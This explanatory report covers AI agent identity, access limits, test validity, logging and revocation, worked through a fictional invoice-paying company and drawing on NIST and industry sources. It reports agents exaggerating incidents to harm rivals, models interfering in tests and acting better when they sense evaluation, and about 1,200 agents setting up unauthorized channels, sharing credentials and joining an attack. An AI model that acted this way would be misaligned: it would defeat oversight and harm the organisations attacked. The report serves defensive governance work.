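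Some agents still exaggerated the severity of their own incident to move ahead in the queue, which their permissions allowed. When Kanchi used a language model to check actions instead, one such exaggeration made the rival miss its deadline, although the checker blocked all direct interference. A new permission review would not flag that action. In the fictional company, an agent that can no longer edit bank details might still get them changed by asking a clerk and describing the new account as confirmed.

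### What a test can miss

A model update can make an agent's behaviour better or worse, so old test results may no longer apply. In the security operations tests, Sonnet 4.5 interfered with its rival in 9 of 10 runs under the most tempting condition, while Sonnet 5.5 never did. A company that switched between them without retesting would misjudge its agent, and the next update could reverse the improvement.

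Changes to tools matter even when the model stays the same. Kanchi's release experiment shows that adding an existing action to a list can change behaviour. A new tool can also create a combination of permissions that the team hasn't tested. The fictional company should therefore repeat the relevant trials when a tool description changes, as well as when a new permission is added.

The test environment may also be unrealistic. Shajari notes that successful trading with simulated money can show that an agent follows its limits, but doesn't fully show how it will handle real losses, partially filled orders or broker outages. A test mailbox of neat, invented invoices would have similar gaps. The team could instead use copies of old invoices, including badly scanned ones, with personal details removed.

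A security team should check how many ordinary tasks an agent completed before treating a lack of harmful actions as reassuring. GPT-6 Astra never interfered in Kanchi's security operations tests, but it returned no text in more than 90% of calls. Kanchi warns against treating the lack of interference as restraint.

Some models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would in real use. Kanchi acknowledges that this may apply to Opus 5.5 and reports that model's results separately from those of Sonnet 5.5. Running more trials in the same environment would not solve the problem, because the agent could recognise those as tests too.

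The team can make tests harder to recognise by mixing unmarked test invoices with real ones and blocking the resulting payments after the agent requests them. If the fictional agent did much worse on these than in the laboratory, the team would have reason to distrust the laboratory results. If it did equally well, it would be less likely that it had done well in the laboratory because it knew it was being tested, although it might have noticed the hidden tests too. Hard limits are useful here because they apply whether or not the agent thinks it is being watched.

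### Tying access to current evidence

A company can also let an agent's access depend on whether its test results still apply. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA) does this in four steps:

1. The system collects evidence, such as test results, monitoring data and human reviews.
2. It checks whether each piece is valid and whether it applies to present conditions.
3. It uses the remaining evidence to decide which claims it can support, such as "this agent handles changed bank details safely".
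4. It applies the company's policy to those claims and sets the agent's current authority, which can't exceed a fixed ceiling.

In this scheme, a record of trials can be valid but no longer applicable. Suppose the fictional company has 300 clean trials with one version of the model. After an update, the record is still genuine, and therefore valid, but it doesn't apply to the agent now in use. The company could lower the payment limit from 10,000 to 1,000 euros until it has repeated the trials. The record could also stop applying without any change to the agent, for example if invoices began to arrive in a language that the trials didn't include.

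Shajari built a prototype for a trading agent and connected it to a simulated broker. The tests covered these cases:

| Change or event | Result |
|---|---|
| The market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent could only propose simulated trades |
| The market returned to normal | The system restored the agent's authority |
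| The same market change occurred under a more risk-tolerant policy | The limit was $5,000, and live trading continued |
| A less thoroughly tested model replaced the old one | The agent's authority shrank |
| Somebody changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changed |
| An order approved before a reduction in authority came up for execution | The system rejected it before it reached the broker |

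The results show that the prototype follows its rules, including the rule to ignore irrelevant changes, but not that it makes agents safer. Shajari fed the changes directly into the system, so the tests didn't measure whether it would notice them in time. Somebody had also specified in advance which evidence depended on which conditions. If that specification omits a dependency, the agent keeps its old authority when the condition changes.

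The evaluation also does not compare the system with a well-built alternative, such as short-lived permissions that expire unless somebody renews them. Shajari developed and tested the system alone and has two pending patent applications in the area. The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It also acknowledges that if an agent can distinguish an evaluation from real work, even genuine and current evidence may overstate how well it behaves, which is a limit of any system that relies on such tests.

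An attacker could even trigger false warnings so that the mechanism repeatedly reduces the agent's authority. For the fictional invoice agent, this would mean late payments and more work for Anna. Shajari suggests requiring corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous but reacting at once to a confirmed security failure.

The fictional company could start with a much simpler version. Each set of trials would list the model version, instructions, tools and kinds of invoice it covered, and would expire after three months. Before each weekly run, ordinary code would compare that list with the agent's current configuration. If anything differed, the payment service would apply the limit of 1,000 euros until the team retested the agent. The code could detect a new model version or tool, but a person would still have to notice when criminals changed their methods.

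## Who is responsible for an agent from creation to removal?

The fictional company's code can lower the invoice agent's payment limit when the agent's test results no longer apply. But the agent's owner has to arrange new trials and decide whether the company still needs the agent. The owner is a named person who is responsible for the agent for as long as it exists.

### Registering the agent

Companies usually follow a set procedure when an employee joins, changes roles or leaves, but they may not consistently record when an agent is created, updated or deleted. PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, based on an interview with the head of the security company Sequretek, explains that a developer can create an agent inside an application in under a minute without involving the central identity system. Sequretek has a commercial interest in the problem, but the Cloud Security Alliance's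 survey also suggests that it exists.

The fictional company could divide the invoice agent's life into six stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The inventory gets an entry with the agent's purpose, tools, model version and instructions | The developer |
| Ownership | Marta, the head of accounts, accepts responsibility and names a deputy | Marta |
| Issue of access | The agent gets an account with the permissions its purpose requires | The security team |
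| Review | After any change to the model, instructions, tools or job, the company checks the permissions and repeats the trials | Marta and the security team |
| Suspension | The agent starts no new work, but its records stay intact | Either of them, without waiting for the other |
| Removal | The company deletes the agent's credentials and connections and keeps its logs | The security team |

The security team can enforce registration by refusing to issue credentials to any agent that isn't in the inventory. That won't catch an agent that an employee runs on a laptop under their own login, because the agent needs no new credential. NIST notes that such local agents make a central register hard to maintain. To find them, the team would have to search company laptops for agent software.

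SpruceID, an identity company, proposes that an agent keep one lasting identity, tied to its organisation, while its permissions last only as long as each task. An auditor could then follow the same agent as its permissions change.

The inventory also has to stay consistent with the systems the agent uses. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggest SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across systems. The fictional company could use it to disable the agent's accounts in the mailbox, supplier records and payment service from one place.

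### What the owner has to do

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that rushes an agent into use to raise purchase orders and gives it an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders above the permitted limits and contracts awarded without competition. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The agent had no named sponsor, its credentials were long-lived, and nobody had declared or enforced how much it could do alone. The case is invented, so it shows how these gaps could combine but not how often they do.

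Adding a sponsor's name to the inventory would have changed little, because an owner needs duties and the power to carry them out. In the fictional company, Marta defines the agent's job, reads a weekly list of its blocked calls, and confirms every three months that the company still needs it. She can suspend it at any time, but only the security team can give it new permissions, and only at her request, so neither can widen the agent's access alone.

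Several people may still share responsibility for a wrong payment. Anna is responsible for what she asked the agent to do and for any payment she approved, Marta for the agent's job and limits, and the security team for whether the payment service enforces those limits. If the company doesn't divide responsibility in advance, investigators may hold only Marta responsible, even if she couldn't have prevented the payment.

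### When the owner leaves

If Marta resigns, the company will disable her login, but the agent has its own account, so it will keep running and its warnings will go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a list of agent risks from the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity. The list includes identities that remain after an agent's removal, dormant credentials that attackers can exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but its authorization doesn't. Kantara had planned to extend its existing risk framework to agents, but decided that they needed a separate one.

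The fictional company can link the agent's inventory entry to its staff records. When Marta's departure date appears in those records, the deputy becomes the temporary owner and has 14 days to accept the role or find someone else. If nobody accepts, the company suspends the agent. Before suspending an agent that controls equipment, such as the one at the fictional pumping station, the company would move the equipment to its safe state or hand control to an operator.

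Forgotten credentials are still dangerous. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authorization may find orphaned credentials and use them to get more access. Removing an agent therefore has to include deleting its keys from configuration files and notes, as well as disabling its account.

### When the agent has created other agents

An agent may start others to handle parts of a task. If each agent may create three others, and each of those may do the same, four generations contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 new agents. Marta can't approve each one, but the program that starts them can enforce a few rules:

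- Record which agent created each new one, and make Marta its owner too.
- Give it no permission that its creator lacks.
- End it when its creator's task ends.
- Stop at a fixed number of agents and generations.

These rules cover only the links that the program creates, but in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents formed their own. Biometric Update cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had set up an unauthorized communication channel. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared information about access, and about 700 joined the attack. A family tree of those agents would not have shown how credentials had passed between them. When one agent in a group misuses a credential, the company should replace the credential, because other agents may still have working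 copies after that agent is removed.

### What a log needs

If the fictional company finds that 4,300 euros went to a criminal, an investigator needs enough detail to follow the payment from Anna's request to the bank. The table shows what one entry could contain.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, instructions version 14 | Which configuration acted |
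| Model | Exact version, with its settings | Whether earlier trials apply |
| User | Anna | Who made the request |
| Grant | Number 311, payments up to 10,000 euros | Which authority the agent used |
| Inputs | Anna's request, invoice 881, and supplier record 212 as it stood at 10:01 | What the model had read |
| Tool call | Schedule 4,300 euros to the account ending 7719 | What the agent attempted |
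| Decision | Allowed under payment rule 6 | Why the payment service accepted it |
| Effect | Payment 5520, queued at 10:02 and sent at 16:00 | What actually happened |

The decision and the effect need separate fields because an allowed payment can still fail at the bank. The supplier record needs a copy or a version number. Otherwise, the investigator may see the supplier's current bank account instead of the one the agent read.

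In Bradshaw's hypothetical case, the evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which is enough alone. An investigator can link such evidence if every system logs the same number for a given request. Without that number, matching entries by time becomes unreliable when several copies of the agent run at once.

A credential proxy adds keys to an agent's requests. Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax points out in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that if all agents share one credential behind the proxy, they look identical in the logs. The proxy therefore has to identify the calling agent and pass that identity on.

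Full inputs can contain bank details and private correspondence, so the log becomes a target for attackers too. The company could store the invoices separately, with stricter access, and log only a fingerprint, or hash, of each one, which is a short value calculated from its text. The company can later use the fingerprint to confirm that a stored invoice is the one the agent read, but can't use it to recover a deleted invoice.

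### Making changes to the log visible

Booth and colleagues asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. One common technique for exposing changes links the entries with a hash function H:

**hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)**

Each fingerprint depends on its own entry and on the fingerprint before it. If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company would copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system every few minutes. The intruder could still change entries written since the last copy without being detected.

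The chain can't show whether an entry was true when the program wrote it, so the payment service should itself record the decision and effect in a log that the agent can't write to.

Intent is harder to record. The program can save Anna's words and the model's written plan, but neither directly shows what led the model to choose the payment.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

After a wrong payment, Anna might ask the agent why it used the new account. The model would produce its answer as it does any other text, from whatever is in its context at that point. That could include the forged invoice, the payment result and Anna's accusing question, but it might no longer include something that influenced the original choice. Even a fluent answer can be a reconstruction, as the PocketOS agent's reply may have been.

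The forged invoice could also shape the agent's explanation. If the forger wrote that the supplier had confirmed the change by phone, the agent may repeat that claim as its reason. An investigator can check the log, and if it contains no call or message to the supplier, the explanation is wrong.

A plan the model wrote before the payment is somewhat better evidence, because the payment's outcome couldn't have influenced it, but it may still leave out what mattered.

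The investigator can also rerun the agent with the saved inputs on copies of the company's systems. Suppose the agent pays the false account in 7 of 20 reruns, but in none of 20 after the investigator removes the passage about changing banks. That is good evidence that the passage contributed to the payment, and it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation of what it did.

Reruns have limits too. According to ExecutiveGov, a US trade publication, participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that incidents are hard to reproduce because outputs can vary under similar conditions. If the supplier has withdrawn the model version involved, the company may not be able to rerun it at all.

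### Revoking authority that has spread

Suspending the fictional invoice agent gets more complicated once it has passed authority to others. A delegation graph shows these grants by linking each giver to its receivers.

| Grant | From | To | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Invoice agent | 10,000 euros |
| 2, made from grant 1 | Invoice agent | Scheduling agent | 10,000 euros |
| 3 | Ben, the purchasing manager | Purchasing agent | 2,000 euros |
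| 4, made from grant 3 | Purchasing agent | Scheduling agent | 2,000 euros |

If the company disables only the invoice agent's account, the scheduling agent can still use grant 2. If it disables the scheduling agent altogether, it also stops Ben's payments. It needs a rule that applies to grants:

**a grant is valid only if nobody has revoked it and the grant it came from is still valid**

When the security team revokes grant 1, the authorization server finds and revokes every grant made from it, directly or through other grants. Here it revokes grant 2 but leaves grants 3 and 4 in place, so the scheduling agent can still pay up to 2,000 euros for Ben. Each request must specify the grant it uses. Otherwise, the agent could make one of Anna's payments with Ben's authority, repeating the confused deputy problem.

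The revocation also has to reach the services. They can check with the authorization server before every action, which makes revocation take effect quickly but makes them depend on that server. They can receive a list of revoked grants, which may arrive late. Or the company can let short-lived tokens expire, although when agents exchange tokens with each other, expiry takes longer than it appears to.

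Suppose each token lasts five minutes, and a server checks only that the old token has not expired before issuing the next. The company revokes Anna's grant at 10:00, just after the first agent receives a token. Shortly before 10:05, that agent exchanges it for a second agent's token, which lasts until almost 10:10. A third agent can then receive one that lasts until almost 10:15. With k agents in the chain and a token lifetime of L, the delay between revocation and the last token's expiry can approach k × L. The server can prevent this by never issuing a token that outlasts the one it replaces, and by checking the grant at each exchange.

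Macaroons are tokens to which a holder can add restrictions without contacting a server, so there is no central list of grants to search. If a payment service issues a macaroon named "payment token 88", every token made from it begins with that name, and the service can reject them all at once. To reject only the copy passed to one recipient and any tokens made from that copy, the service needs a separate identifier, which the agent must have added when it passed the token on.

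### Actions already under way

Revoking a grant stops new requests. It doesn't necessarily stop a payment that the payment service accepted at 10:02 and will send at 16:00. A thorough suspension at 14:00 has to deal with each state separately:

| State of the action | What the fictional company does |
|---|---|
| The agent has planned it but not requested it | The payment service rejects the request |
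| It is waiting in a queue | The service holds it until a person decides |
| The bank is processing it | Anna asks the bank to stop it |
| It is complete | Anna tries to recover the money |

A check just before each payment goes out, or the numbered versions of authority that Shajari proposes, can automatically catch queued payments that depend on a revoked grant. Both require the queue to store the grant number with each payment. If it stores only the amount and destination, nobody can tell which grant a payment depended on.

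An agent can also leave other things running, such as a recurring payment, a rule that forwards mail, or a note for another agent to act on next week. Before removing the invoice agent, the team should search the effects recorded in its log for anything that will act later. The team should also copy the agent's memory and logs before deleting its account, because deletion could destroy evidence the team needs.

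Participants at the NIST workshop reached a similar view of containment. According to ExecutiveGov, isolating a single machine may not stop a compromised agent that can use several tools and connected services. The workshop report instead discusses containment based on what the agent is authorised to reach, along with credential revocation and more detailed monitoring. It also calls for records of activity inside the agent's loop, because conventional monitoring of networks and logins may miss prompt injection or a change in the model's behaviour.

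### Tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

Attackers can exploit an AI product's access without influencing its model. Drift, a chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected it to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers.

Google's threat intelligence team reported that from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts. They searched the data for further secrets, including passwords and keys to cloud services. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft later reported that the attackers had entered its GitHub account between March and June, then reached Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens.

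The attackers could call Salesforce directly with the stolen tokens, without going through the chatbot. Neither a filter for planted instructions nor a perfectly behaved model would have stopped them. Tying the tokens to a key could have made them less useful to the attackers.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, which closed that route but didn't disable any passwords or keys the attackers had found in the exported data. Each customer had to find and replace those itself, so recovery was much slower for customers without an inventory of their connections and stored secrets.

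### Evidence held by other companies

After an incident like Drift, suppliers hold much of the evidence. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the workshop found the same difficulty with AI systems generally, because model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the technical records and the means of fixing a fault. They wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments to preserve evidence.

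For the fictional company, specific contract terms would matter more than a general promise to cooperate. If its accounting supplier deletes logs after 30 days and another supplier complains about a missing payment after 60, the company can't use its right to audit those logs because they no longer exist. The contract should set a retention period longer than the company usually takes to discover fraud, and require notice before the accounting supplier changes or withdraws a model.

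A company with no contract has even less to rely on if somebody else's agent attacks it, because the attacker's records belong to another organisation. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. A bill that US Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would create a five-member federal board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, but the board would have no power to regulate.

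### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. In its announcement, CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps among the new risks. Privilege escalation means gaining more access than was granted, as an agent at the fictional company would if it used a forgotten key. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody designed, such as two of the company's agents beginning to pass each other credentials.

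The agencies advise companies not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also call for strong identity management, several layers of defence, continuous monitoring and regular assessments. CISA recommends that companies fit these measures into their existing cybersecurity frameworks, which supports the view that agents don't need an entirely separate regime.

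These are recommendations, not legal requirements, and the announcement doesn't specify a numerical limit on access. A company would still have to turn "limited autonomy" into a specific rule, such as a payment limit of 1,000 euros.

### NIST's path to a practice guide

NIST is working towards more detailed instructions. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents, and invited comments until 2 April. They asked how to revoke an agent's keys and how to link its actions to a person's authorization so that neither can later be denied. They also asked whether permissions could change as an agent gains tools, and who may see an answer that combines data from several sources.

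The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session by one of the paper's co-authors. The number shows wide interest, but not agreement. NIST followed the paper with the August post on weak identity practices. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September NIST outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and operations.

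On 27 October, Booth (2026) presented ten principles, written with three colleagues, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them by theme. The table's right-hand column is a judgement based on the standards and tests in earlier sections, not NIST's own assessment.

| Theme | At the fictional company | How far existing technology goes |
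|---|---|---|
| An accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems the agent works for | The agent has its own account | Available for agents inside one company |
| A link to whoever launched the agent | The inventory and tokens lead to a named person | Possible, but formats differ and chains across companies are difficult |
| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | Payment access ends after the weekly run | Short-lived tokens exist, but choosing minimal permissions for an unpredictable plan remains hard |
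| Human involvement when the stakes rise | Anna confirms a changed bank account | Available, but people may approve without reading |
| Separation of what an agent may do from what it decides to try | The payment service refuses a forbidden call, whatever the model chose | Available for effects that the rules can describe |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | The payment service writes a linked log | The techniques exist, but common agent frameworks don't supply them by default |

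The tenets depend on each other. Biometric Update says that preventing a confused deputy takes the combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which fits the evidence on adaptive attacks.

The ten tenets are voluntary for private companies because a NIST blog post creates no legal duty, though a contract or regulator could require a company to follow them. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, so a supplier that claims complete compliance should have to show how it handles difficult cases, such as revocation through a chain of agents.

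The project will end with a practice guide containing example systems, build details and lessons from laboratory work with commercial products. The guide could help more than the principles do, because it can show whether the parts work together. But products that work in a laboratory may still be hard to connect to a company's old accounting software.

NIST also plans to revise its guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. ExecutiveGov reports that the new version could cover harm from an AI system's malfunction as well as attacks. That would include both ways the fictional invoice agent can send money to the wrong account. NIST's newer documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. The new term doesn't mean that these guides cover only more powerful systems.

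### When a site's owner objects

The first NIST project covers agents inside companies and the systems they use there. Booth and colleagues leave access by outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. But a customer may want an agent to use a shop's website, and the shop may refuse to allow it.

Amazon took that dispute to court in November 2025, suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users. The agent could enter a customer's password-protected Amazon account with the customer's permission but not Amazon's. Amazon argued that Perplexity was breaking computer fraud law and disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user.

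In March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against Comet's access to those accounts. She found that Amazon was likely to show that the customer's permission didn't amount to authorization from Amazon. An appeals court temporarily put the injunction on hold later that month. Neither order was a final decision on the law.

The judge's reasoning would add the site owner's permission to the conditions for a permitted action, which already include the user's rights, the agent's grant and the policy of the organisation running the agent. If the fictional invoice agent collected invoices from suppliers' websites, Marta would need to check that each supplier permits agents, even where Anna has a valid login.
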